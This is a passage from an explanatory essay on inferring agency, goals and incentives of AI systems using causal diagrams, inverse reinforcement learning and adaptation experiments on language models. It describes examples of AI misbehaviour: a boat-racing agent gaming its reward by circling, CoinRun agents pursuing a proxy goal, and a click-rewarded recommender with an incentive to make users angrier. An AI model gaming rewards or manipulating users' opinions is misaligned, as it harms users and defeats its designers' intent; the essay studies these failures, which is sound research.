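If the levers swap payout rates, the probability of picking left falls to 0.2, so M_X responds to M_U. To check that it responds for the sake of the payout, the experimenter makes both levers pay with the same probability p. The algorithm then picks left with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The response disappears, as it should for a terminal edge, so the choice of lever is a decision and the payout is its utility.

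The check can fail if the experimenter looks too early. If the algorithm always starts with the left lever, it picks left in the second round with probability p, so it still responds to p when its choice makes no difference. Over many rounds the share of left picks approaches one half, unless p is exactly 1, in which case the algorithm never leaves the left lever. This is one reason to measure a rule only after learning has settled, as Kenton and colleagues do.

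Everitt is right that a modeller who knows which events repeat can construct a division, but the modeller doesn't have to use it. Another modeller could keep the first round in the graph and draw arrows from X₁ and U₁ to X₂. The rule for X₂ is then "stay if paid, otherwise switch", and it doesn't change whatever the levers pay. Nothing adapts, so by the test there is no decision. The two modellers agree about every pick the algorithm will make, but disagree about whether its experience is an input to the rule or part of the rule. Unlike in the mouse example, their labels differ.

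Everitt's division is better for asking whether the algorithm's learned behavior would change with the payouts, and the other is better for asking whether its learning method would. The learning method wouldn't change, although the programmer might have written a different algorithm for a different machine.

### Thermostats, reflexes and trained policies

The programmer's role raises the question of how far back in time a system extends, which Kenton and colleagues discuss using a thermostat. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is too cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat.

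Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The two conclusions depend on different choices of the mechanism variable M_D. For the thermostat alone, M_D is the switching rule in the box on the wall, which stays the same if the heater is altered. With the creation process included, M_D is the rule the designers would put in the box, which depends on what they know about the heater.

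They reach the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, whereas retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. On their definition, the training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. They regard this as an insight and not just an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

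Leventov expected most readers to find this strange, because they think of an agent as a physical object, and a thermostat plus its design history is an unusual one. Leventov also pointed out that "policy" can mean either an abstract description of behaviour or a copy of that description on a disk, and that neither sounds like an agent.

The wind-up toy shows that including the creation process doesn't make everything an agent. If a toymaker set the gears to make the toy go right because the cheese is usually there, the toymaker and the toy together pass the test. If the toymaker only wanted a toy that moves, the gears would have been the same wherever the cheese was, so the direction does not adapt for the sake of the cheese, even with the toymaker included.

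Everitt gave a similar answer about the spinal reflex and the ant. Each would be different if it had evolved in a different world, so each reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt was more interested in what might be called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed and gave no formal definition.

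One way to develop them is to ask how quickly a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing mechanisms for different lengths of time. People can respond to cold weather within minutes by dressing more warmly, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. A week-long cold spell would therefore reveal the person's adaptation but not the species'. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning, and learning from others, and think language models probably belong in the last group.

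The thermostat doesn't adapt within a winter, but its manufacturer may adapt within a few years. The system should therefore include the manufacturer if the goal is to explain why thermostats are so good at keeping rooms warm, but not if the goal is to predict what the one on the wall will do tonight with the altered heater. MacDermott and colleagues also mention adding mechanism variables for the mechanism variables, to represent preferences about one's own preferences. These added variables could also represent the programmer's choice of a learning rule separately from the habits that the rule produces.

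### Fixed weights and a changing context

Kenton and colleagues say only that a frozen policy "in general" won't be an agent, and frozen policies differ a great deal. Suppose training always put the cheese on the left, and one trained policy simply goes left, which makes it like the toy. Another policy sees the cheese and goes towards it. This policy's rule stays the same when the cheese is usually on the right, but it then usually goes right, so an observer who recorded only its direction might think the rule had adapted. The policy would still walk towards the cheese even if an experimenter always moved the cheese to a random side afterwards. Its response doesn't depend on its move having any effect, so the response is not a decision under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

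A language model is a harder case. If one controls a character in a simulated world where somebody has weakened gravity, its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed, but it may still detect that the character jumps too far, infer why, and make smaller jumps. It might also detect it if jumping stopped having any effect.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes this kind of learning formally. A model attempts a task several times, and its context, the text it can currently read, records each attempt and its reward:

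```
C_t = (attempt 1, reward 1), …, (attempt t − 1, reward t − 1)

policy in attempt t = π_θ( · | q, C_t )
```

Here θ stands for the weights and q for the description of the task. The policy in attempt t changes as the context grows, although θ never does. The context has the same role as the first round at the slot machine. A modeller can treat it as an input to a fixed rule or as part of the rule, and can also go back to training. This gives three choices for one language model:

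| What M_D stands for | What can change it | Is the model's action a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed function from text to actions, π_θ | nothing, once training has ended | no |
| The behaviour that the current context induces, π_θ( · \| q, C_t ) | a change that the model can discover or read about | yes, if the response passes the tests for a terminal edge |
| The function that training would produce | training in a different environment | yes, for a system that includes the training, if it passes the same tests |

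Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about frozen policies uses the first row, and their conclusion about the training process uses the third. The second row treats a language model as they treat the mouse, whose memories of earlier runs are part of its rule. It would be odd to treat the model differently merely because its memories are text.

Kenton and colleagues' mouse adapts only between episodes, but a language model may adapt during one. For example, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) places models in a grid world where moves can suddenly become more likely to slip, with no visible change to the map. To apply the definition here, the modeller must count each step as a round and allow enough steps for the model's behaviour to settle.

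### Experiments on adaptation in context

Whether a fixed model adapts in this way has to be tested, and the answer varies between models and even between runs. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments, on a task almost identical to the slot machine. One option paid out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, until the experimenters swapped them after 50 trials. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the old option, and in some runs it kept choosing that option throughout. The slot-machine algorithm's one-line rule would have done better. But Centaur was trained to imitate people, so these failures may not be typical of models trained to succeed at tasks.

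Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, used a harder version of the same idea. In each of 256 episodes, a model handled a series of cases in a setting such as healthcare or cybersecurity, choosing one of four actions for each, from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determined which action was best, given the facts of the case. The model could test the rule without limit on cases it made up. At some point, the experimenters changed the rule without notice, replacing one of the relevant facts with another and reversing the effect of a third.

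On a scale where random choices earn 0 per cent and perfect choices earn 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eight models with 67 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 8. When the hidden rule stayed the same throughout, scores rose by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 14.7 points, which suggests that it could learn a rule but was slow to replace it. GPT-6 Sol hardly gained at all. The weakest models gained less than a point because they had learned so little that changing the rule had little effect on their scores.

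Another of their comparisons supports the second row of the table. The experimenters normally deleted finished cases from a model's context, leaving the payoffs and the results of its own tests. When they kept the finished cases, the average score rose by 9.4 points, although one model did worse. The weights were the same in both conditions, so predicting a model's choices would require knowing what was in its context.

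Wang and colleagues changed how actions lead to payoffs. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, instead kept the goal fixed and changed the means, as an experimenter does who changes the ice and leaves the cheese alone. Their models carried out tasks on a computer by typing commands. The experimenters looked at successful solutions, identified something that they took for granted, and made it false. A solution might save a file in a certain folder, for example, so in the new version nobody could write to that folder. They kept a new version only if the original reference solution now failed and an adapted one worked. These are some results for 140 pairs of tasks, as the percentage that each model solved at the first attempt:

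| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Average of all seven models | 84.1 | 53.4 |

The models did much worse on the changed tasks, but they still solved over half of them without retraining or being told what had changed. Some of these successes may not involve adaptation, because a model could have happened to choose an approach that didn't rely on the broken assumption. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage, since the experimenters used it to construct the tasks and discarded any that it never solved.

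In a third version, the instructions mentioned the change but didn't say how to respond to it. This recovered a substantial part of the lost performance across the models. A model that fails without the hint may therefore be able to adapt but lack the information that something has changed, like the firm that hasn't heard about the lottery in the hiring game. However, the models often encountered evidence of the change without identifying its cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the approach that had failed and then give up.

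### Responses without reasons

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues both show that behaviour responds when the consequences of actions change, but this is only part of the test for a decision. For a terminal edge, the response must also disappear when the actions have no consequences, and neither experiment included such a condition. They therefore can't rule out that a model copies whatever worked earlier in its context without acting to obtain the reward. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that learning from attempts and rewards in context is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

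The missing condition would be easy to add to Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The experimenters could give all four actions the same payoff in each case, let the model learn this, and then vary the size of that payoff. A model that chooses actions to get the payoff would have no reason to change its choices. If the model's choices still changed with the payoff, its earlier responses might have been a habit, like walking towards visible cheese.

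Robots also raise the question of which parts belong to the system. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single policy for walking and wheeled robots that adapts to different bodies and physical conditions using a long record of its recent experience, so the adaptation happens inside the policy. *RoboAda* (2026) instead adds a separate layer to five frozen robot policies, which succeed less often when the physics changes in ways they can't observe. The layer tracks several hypotheses about what has changed. M_D stays the same if it is the rule of the frozen policy, but it can adapt if it is the rule of the policy and the layer together.

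Training can also continue during use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares models that keep their weights frozen and only accumulate context over a stream of tasks to models that also update their weights. The second group has no finished policy that a modeller could separate from its training.

If a proper agent is one that adapts without retraining, then a language model with fixed weights can be one to some degree. Its ability to adapt still comes from training. Singh and colleagues trained models on thousands of altered tasks and found that they got better at handling changes they had never encountered. But humans owe their ability to learn to evolution, and Everitt still counts them as proper agents. Training may have taught a model to try another approach when a command fails, even if it never included the folder that the model now has to work around.

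## Whether behaviour shows which variable is the goal

Even if we know that a mouse's direction is a decision and have settled what counts as its policy, we may not know what goal the decision serves. A mouse that keeps going right could want the cheese that is usually there, the warmth of the right-hand square, or nothing in particular.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study this problem. They start with an agent's policy and try to infer its reward function, which assigns a reward to each state or action. The agent's utility is the total reward it collects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

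### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal and found a large set of them. One of these functions is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because no action is better than any other. Abel and colleagues trace this observation to a 1998 paper by Russell.

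Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero, but can still lead to a bad choice among the rest. For example, suppose the mouse on ice always goes right. If cheese is worth 1, going right is worth 0.70 and going left 0.30, a margin of 0.40. If being in the right-hand square is worth 1 and cheese is worth nothing, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, a margin of 0.50. By this rule, we would conclude that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square, only because its choice affects its position more reliably than it affects whether it gets cheese.

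### Disliking cheese or misjudging the ice

Now take a mouse on the same ice that always goes left. Let w be the value of cheese to this mouse, which is negative if it dislikes cheese. Let q be the probability, in the mouse's opinion, that it ends up on the side it chose, and p the probability, again in its opinion, that the cheese is on the right. Then

```
value of going right − value of going left = w × (2q − 1) × (2p − 1)
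```

For a mouse that likes cheese (w = 1) and knows the facts (q = 0.75 and p = 0.9), the result is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, as before. The mouse goes left if the product is negative, which can happen in four ways:

| Value of cheese (w) | Where the mouse expects to end up | Where it expects the cheese | Advantage of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | the side it chose (q = 0.75) | right (p = 0.9) | −0.40 |
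| 1 | the other side (q = 0.25) | right (p = 0.9) | −0.40 |
| 1 | the side it chose (q = 0.75) | left (p = 0.1) | −0.40 |
| −1 | the other side (q = 0.25) | left (p = 0.1) | −0.40 |

The first mouse dislikes cheese, while the second likes it and believes that the ice reverses its steps. Their preference for going left is equally strong, so we can't tell them apart by counting how often they go right by mistake.

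An experimenter can remove the false beliefs by putting the mouse on dry ground with the cheese in plain view. If it now walks towards the cheese, it presumably likes cheese, and if it walks away, it presumably doesn't. But these conclusions assume that the mouse does what it thinks best. A mouse that liked cheese and reliably chose the worst option would also walk away.

### Simplicity and errors of planning

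The last mouse is implausible, but it is hard to say why. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

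Any reward function fits any policy π, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows, as its main result, that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, even though such planners seem contrived.

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function yields the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a small addition to become a program for the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. For the mouse that walks away from visible cheese, they are:

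| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Walk away from the cheese, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for walking away, 0 for walking towards the cheese |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for walking away, 0 for walking towards the cheese |

Absurd pairs are thus among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. A second argument starts from a pair we would find reasonable. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more characters of code, but under it the agent's preferences are the opposite of what we thought.

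Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to quantify people's biases. For example, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number changes how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is less relevant to a mouse with a one-line policy, for which all the explanations are short. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the reasonable pair could be the shortest. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it works in any language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

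They conclude that observers need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, when a man runs for a train and misses it, people assume he wanted to catch it rather than miss it.

The methods in earlier sections rely on assumptions of this kind too. Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents play optimally, and the agents in Orseau and colleagues' calculation usually take the best action. MacDermott and colleagues' proposed score measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a random guess would, and it is the same for a utility function and its negative. That symmetry matters less if we only want to label a diagram, because we can know which variable a decision is about without knowing which values of that variable the agent prefers. A mouse that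 loves cheese and one that hates it both adapt to where the cheese is, so we label getting cheese "utility" in both cases.

### What further environments reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the uncertainty about an agent's reward function into two kinds. The first is a matter of representation. If we double every reward or add 5 to each, the same policies remain optimal, so the difference has no practical importance. The second arises because we have observed the agent in too few situations, and we can reduce it by observing more.

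An experimenter who can choose the situations needs surprisingly few. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same private rewards to a series of tasks, each of which adds a known reward of its own. A driver, for instance, cares about courtesy in every task, while one task rewards parking the car. Their method is a binary search. To apply it to the mouse, let the right-hand square be worth some unknown amount between −1 and 1, measured in food pellets. The mouse may stay there or move to a plain square worth 0, and the experimenter adds a reward or a charge for staying:

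| Added reward for staying | What the mouse does | Value of the warm square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | between 0 and 1 |
| −0.5 | leaves | between 0 and 0.5 |
| −0.25 | stays | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| −0.375 | leaves | between 0.25 and 0.375 |

Each task halves the range, so after ten tasks it is about 0.002 wide. The experimenter can search for the values of all the squares at once, so a larger world doesn't require more tasks.

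If somebody else chooses the tasks, there is no such guarantee, because the same uninformative task could come up every time. An assistant acting for the person would then never learn the person's rewards, but it could copy what the person did the first time. Amin and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes only a limited number of serious mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

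Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments are typically enough if the agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Such an agent sometimes makes mistakes, and how often it picks an action reveals how strongly it prefers that action, whereas a perfectly rational agent reveals only which action is best.

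Even so, one environment is not enough to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which correspond to how much the agent values being in that state, given everything it can do from there. Whatever values we choose, some set of rewards fits the policy. An agent may take an action because it likes the action or because it likes where the action leads, and the policy alone does not show which.

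A simple case shows how a second environment helps. Suppose the mouse enjoys setting off to the right more than setting off to the left, by an amount a, and values ending up in the right-hand square more than ending up in the left-hand one, by an amount b. If q is the probability that it ends up on its chosen side, and it knows this, then

```
log [ P(goes right) / P(goes left) ] = a + b × (2q − 1)
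```

On the usual ice, q is 0.75. If the mouse goes right 73 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is about 1.0, so a + 0.5b = 1. Many values of a and b satisfy this. The experimenter now scatters grit, which raises q to 0.95:

| Hypothesis | a | b | Share going right on ice | Share going right on grit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only likes setting off to the right | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| It likes both | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 80% |
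| It only likes being on the right | 0 | 2 | 73% | 86% |

If the mouse goes right 80 per cent of the time on grit, we have a second equation, a + 0.9b = 1.4, and the only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments determine the rewards up to a constant if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to states or in how much the agent discounts the future. In practice, a small difference makes the estimate sensitive to measurement error. If the experimenter had changed q only from 0.75 to 0.76, an error of 0.01 in the measured change in log odds would have shifted the estimate of b by 0.5. With grit, the same error shifts it by 0.025. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an easily checked condition that holds exactly when the observed environments determine the rewards.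 It also gives conditions under which we can work out the best policy for a new environment even though the rewards remain uncertain.

All these results depend on an assumption about how rational the agent is. Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume a precise pattern of mistakes. But real mistakes are often systematic. Under either assumption, we would conclude that a smoker who tries to quit and fails every evening prefers smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching such a person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner may make mistakes there too. Offering the mouse pellets doesn't solve this problem either. If the mouse left the square whenever the experimenter offered more pellets for staying, we couldn't tell whether it disliked pellets or chose badly.

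### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

If we already know an agent's utility, we can instead infer its beliefs from its choices. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent's choices can reveal its entire causal model of whatever affects its utility. This requires knowing what the agent would do after each of a large set of changes to its environment, and the agent must choose well every time.

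The method involves finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether the cheese is on the left or the right and earns 1 for a correct guess. The experimenter announces that she will move the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. If p is the agent's probability that the cheese was initially on the right, "right" is the better guess while p(1 − m) > 0.5. An agent that switches to "left" at m = 4/9 therefore has p = 0.5/(5/9) = 0.9, and one that switches at m = 1/6 has p = 0.6.

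The same technique can reveal the agent's causal beliefs. Suppose a lamp is usually on when the cheese is on the right. The cheese may set off the lamp, or somebody may put the cheese where the lamp is shining. The experimenter tells the agent that she has turned the lamp off herself, then repeats the procedure. If the switching point moves, the agent believes that the lamp affects where the cheese is; otherwise, it treats the lamp only as a sign of where the cheese is.

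This works even if agents' choices fall slightly short of the best. We then recover an approximate model, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Exceptions occur only in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable that makes the amount of cheese more erratic without changing the average has no effect on the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, so we can't tell from its choices whether it knows about that variable.

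Richens and Everitt mainly conclude that an agent must have learned a causal model to adapt to enough changes. Their proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. This includes guessing where the cheese is but excludes walking to it across ice, where the mouse's choice affects the utility through its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction and extend the result to sequences of decisions. They also describe conditions under which one adaptable agent reveals enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

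Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, illustrates the wider class of tasks with a smart sprinkler. The controller's decision and the rain both affect how damp the lawn is, and the controller's utility rewards a damp lawn and penalises wasted water. As future work, Ceriscioli proposes studying the causal beliefs of agents that do not choose optimally, for instance to find out which parts of its environment an AI system considers safe to manipulate. This would be especially useful for analysing the mouse that misjudges the ice.

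But an experimenter who assumes the wrong utility will infer the wrong beliefs. Suppose the guessing agent gets a utility of 2 for a correct "left" and only 1 for a correct "right". It then guesses "right" only when p(1 − m) is above 2/3. With p = 0.9, it switches to "left" at about m = 0.26, and an experimenter who thinks both correct guesses have the same utility infers p = 0.675. She would conclude that the agent is badly informed, even though it knows exactly how often the cheese is on the right. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals by making assumptions about beliefs and rationality, and Richens and Everitt's method infers beliefs by making assumptions about the goal and rationality, so neither works if we know nothing about the agent's goal or beliefs.

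### Means that look like ends

It can be hard to tell an agent's goal from a step towards it, even when the agent's beliefs are correct and its choices are optimal. An agent that wants something has a reason to influence any variable through which its decision affects that thing. Everitt and colleagues call this reason an instrumental control incentive. The mouse has one for its position, since it can get the cheese only by reaching the right square.

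MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score sometimes can't be lower for the means than for the end. Let T be the end and S a set of variables that blocks every path between the decision D and T, so that once we know S, learning D tells us nothing more about T. Then

```
score of D with respect to T  ≤  score of D with respect to S
```

where each score is the highest over all utility functions of the variables in question. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S, by giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it:

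```
U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t)
```

For the mouse on ice, T is whether it gets the cheese and S is its position. If getting the cheese has a utility of 1, the right-hand square gets a utility of 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1, because those are the chances of finding cheese there. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that it values the squares at 0.9 and 0.1. MacDermott and colleagues call variables like the mouse's position *pseudo-terminal goals*.

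A mouse that always goes right can score 0.69 for both the cheese and its position. The score for position can also be higher than the score for the cheese. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the mouse's choice doesn't affect its chance of getting cheese, so the score for the cheese is 0, but a mouse that always goes right still scores 0.69 for its position.

The theorem requires S to block every path. If the mouse can see the cheese, the cheese's location affects both the mouse's choice and whether it succeeds, so the mouse's position alone no longer blocks every path. When the cheese is equally often on either side, a mouse that follows it scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its own position, because it wants to be on the right in some runs and on the left in others. The theorem therefore applies when the agent wants the means to take the same value whatever else happens.

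In practice, an observer doesn't need to follow an agent's plans to the end. If a plan can affect next week only through tomorrow's variables, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards next week's.

Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test gives a different answer for the mouse on ice. It labels the cheese as the utility and the position as a chance variable, because the mouse stops caring where it ends up once a coin toss decides whether it gets cheese. The methods disagree because they use different evidence. The values 0.9 and 0.1 reflect where the cheese usually is. As long as that location stays fixed, no behaviour can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to be in squares with those values. The adaptation test breaks the link between the square and the cheese, and then the two mice behave differently.

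The predictive score agrees with the adaptation test if we base both on the same evidence. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half of the runs and usually on the left in the other half, and the mouse knows which kind of run it is in. We then add a variable for the usual side as a parent of D. A mouse that wants cheese always goes to the usual side, so it scores 0.69 for cheese. It goes right half the time, and fixed values for the two squares can't predict when, so it scores 0 for its position. The theorem no longer applies, because the usual side affects both the mouse's choice and its success. A mouse that likes the warm square always goes right, so it scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for its position.

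So the predictive score measures how much a variable helps to forecast behaviour in familiar conditions, and for that purpose the position is as good a goal as the cheese. To predict what the mouse will do after the cheese moves, we have to separate the means from the end, which requires changing something.

### Systems that learned a proxy

Training an AI system in a single kind of environment leaves the same ambiguity. If two outcomes always occur together in training, a policy that pursues either of them earns full reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped competently but often ignored the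 coin and continued to the end of the level.

This failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, differs from giving a system the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which an agent never finished the course because it had found it could score highly by crashing round in circles. The designers had rewarded something they didn't want. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the agents learned to do something else that had always earned it.

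Collecting the coin is the utility of the training process under the adaptation test, because training would have produced a different policy if the coin had been elsewhere. But that utility does not describe well what the finished policy does on a level where the coin has moved.

MacDermott and colleagues cite this work when they distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only in some conditions. On the training levels, their score could not have shown whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, if the cheese is always on the right and the mouse on dry ground always goes right, the mouse scores 0.69 both for cheese and for being on the right. If the cheese is then on the left half the time, where the mouse can see it, and the mouse still always goes right, its score for cheese falls to 0. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different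 scores if they differ only in their first step and that step takes them to different parts of the environment.

The new levels show that "it wants the coin" predicts the agent's behaviour badly, but they don't show what the agent does want. It may want to reach the end of the level, or it may have no goal and simply move right, like the toy. It may even want the coin but fail to recognise it anywhere else, which would be a mistake about the world, not the goal. Each hypothesis needs a further test. For example, if a mouse wants cheese but wrongly expects it on the right, it should turn back when it finds the right-hand square empty. Similarly, the language model in an earlier section that fetched a useless key may have valued keys or just expected to need one.

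### Looking for the goal inside the network

MacDermott and colleagues expect that examining a system's internals could reveal which variables it would keep pursuing if its environment changed, but in 2024 they considered the methods for doing this immature. They planned to apply their score to utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input.

The evidence since then is limited. Rajcic and Søgaard report that Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback, treating sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier could at most show that a system has a goal, not which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves failed to read a network's task from its raw weights, but this is weak evidence, as an earlier section explained.

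Their better argument doesn't depend on that experiment. A mouse might learn to look for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would find "yellow". Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things depends partly on what else in its world is yellow, and the brain doesn't contain that information. They also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, and conclude that an animal may not need to represent a goal to reach it.

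Internal evidence is still useful in the yellow example, because the internal description is better for predicting behaviour in new conditions. If we know that the mouse is looking for something yellow, we can predict that it will run to a lemon. We couldn't have learned this by watching it in a world where only cheese is yellow.

Looking inside an agent may be more useful for finding its beliefs than its goals, and beliefs are half of what we need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, experimenters took a step in this direction by extracting a map of a grid from a language model. When the model's wrong moves match errors in its map, they are only weak evidence that it wanted to go somewhere else, though it is uncertain whether the model used that map. For the mouse that goes left, an experimenter would have to find a belief that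 the ice reverses the mouse's steps, correct that belief, and see whether the mouse then went right.

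## How a wrong label misstates what a system is trying to do

People who analyse AI systems with influence diagrams usually want to know what the system has reason to influence, such as a user's opinions or the sensor that measures its success. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) shows how to work this out from a labelled diagram. An error in the diagram can make the result wrong, and conclusions about the safety of a design have depended on a single label or a missing arrow.

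### Instrumental control incentives

An agent may want to control something that it cannot affect. Under an earlier definition of incentives, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, therefore ask what an agent would use its decision to control. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. She would gladly cure the students who are ill, but her decision doesn't affect their health. It does affect attendance, which affects the test results, so she has a reason to use her decision to control attendance.

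An instrumental control incentive is a reason of this kind. To test for one on a variable X, keep the agent's actual decision, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy:

```
E[ U, with X as it would be under d | what the agent observes ]
    ≠  E[ U | what the agent observes ]
```

The mouse on ice goes right and has an expected utility of 0.70. If it ended up where going left would have taken it, its expected utility would be 0.30, so it has an incentive to control its position. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, both expected utilities would be 0.5 and the mouse would have no such incentive.

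Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that some choice of functions and probabilities would create one, exactly when a directed path runs from D through X to a utility. The mouse's diagram has such a path whether or not the cheese is evenly placed, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If there is no path, one can rule out an incentive without knowing the functions or probabilities.

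The absence of a path is the stronger finding and the one people use to argue that a design is safe. It means an agent pursuing the labelled utility has nothing to gain by influencing X, though the agent may still change X a great deal as a side effect. The method also cannot compare the strength of two incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Since the labelled utility is usually the training objective, the finding describes what training rewards. Applied to the CoinRun agents, the method would have attributed to them an incentive to reach the coin, but they often ignored the coin once it had moved.

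### A recommender and its model of the user

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user, not to get more clicks by changing the user's opinions.

Suppose the system shows a user either calm or angry posts for a week. Users click on 50 per cent of calm posts. They click on 40 per cent of angry posts if their opinions haven't changed, but a week of angry posts makes them angrier, and they then click on 70 per cent. The system therefore shows angry posts. If the user saw the same angry posts but kept the opinions they would have had after a calm week, the click rate would drop from 70 to 40 per cent. So there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

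The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, given an estimate of the user's original opinions:

```
reward for actual clicks:
    posts → later opinions → clicks    posts → clicks

reward for predicted clicks:
    posts → later opinions
    posts → predicted clicks
    original opinions → estimate of opinions → predicted clicks
```

In the second diagram, no path leads from the user's later opinions to the utility, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the system would have no incentive to change them.

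Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the click model came from. Companies commonly fit such models to the clicks of past users, and some of those users had already been reading angry posts. Suppose half of the recorded views of angry posts came from people whom the posts had already made angrier. The model then predicts a click rate of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55 per cent for angry posts, which beats the 50 per cent for calm ones. If angry posts had never changed anybody's opinions, it would have predicted 40 per cent:

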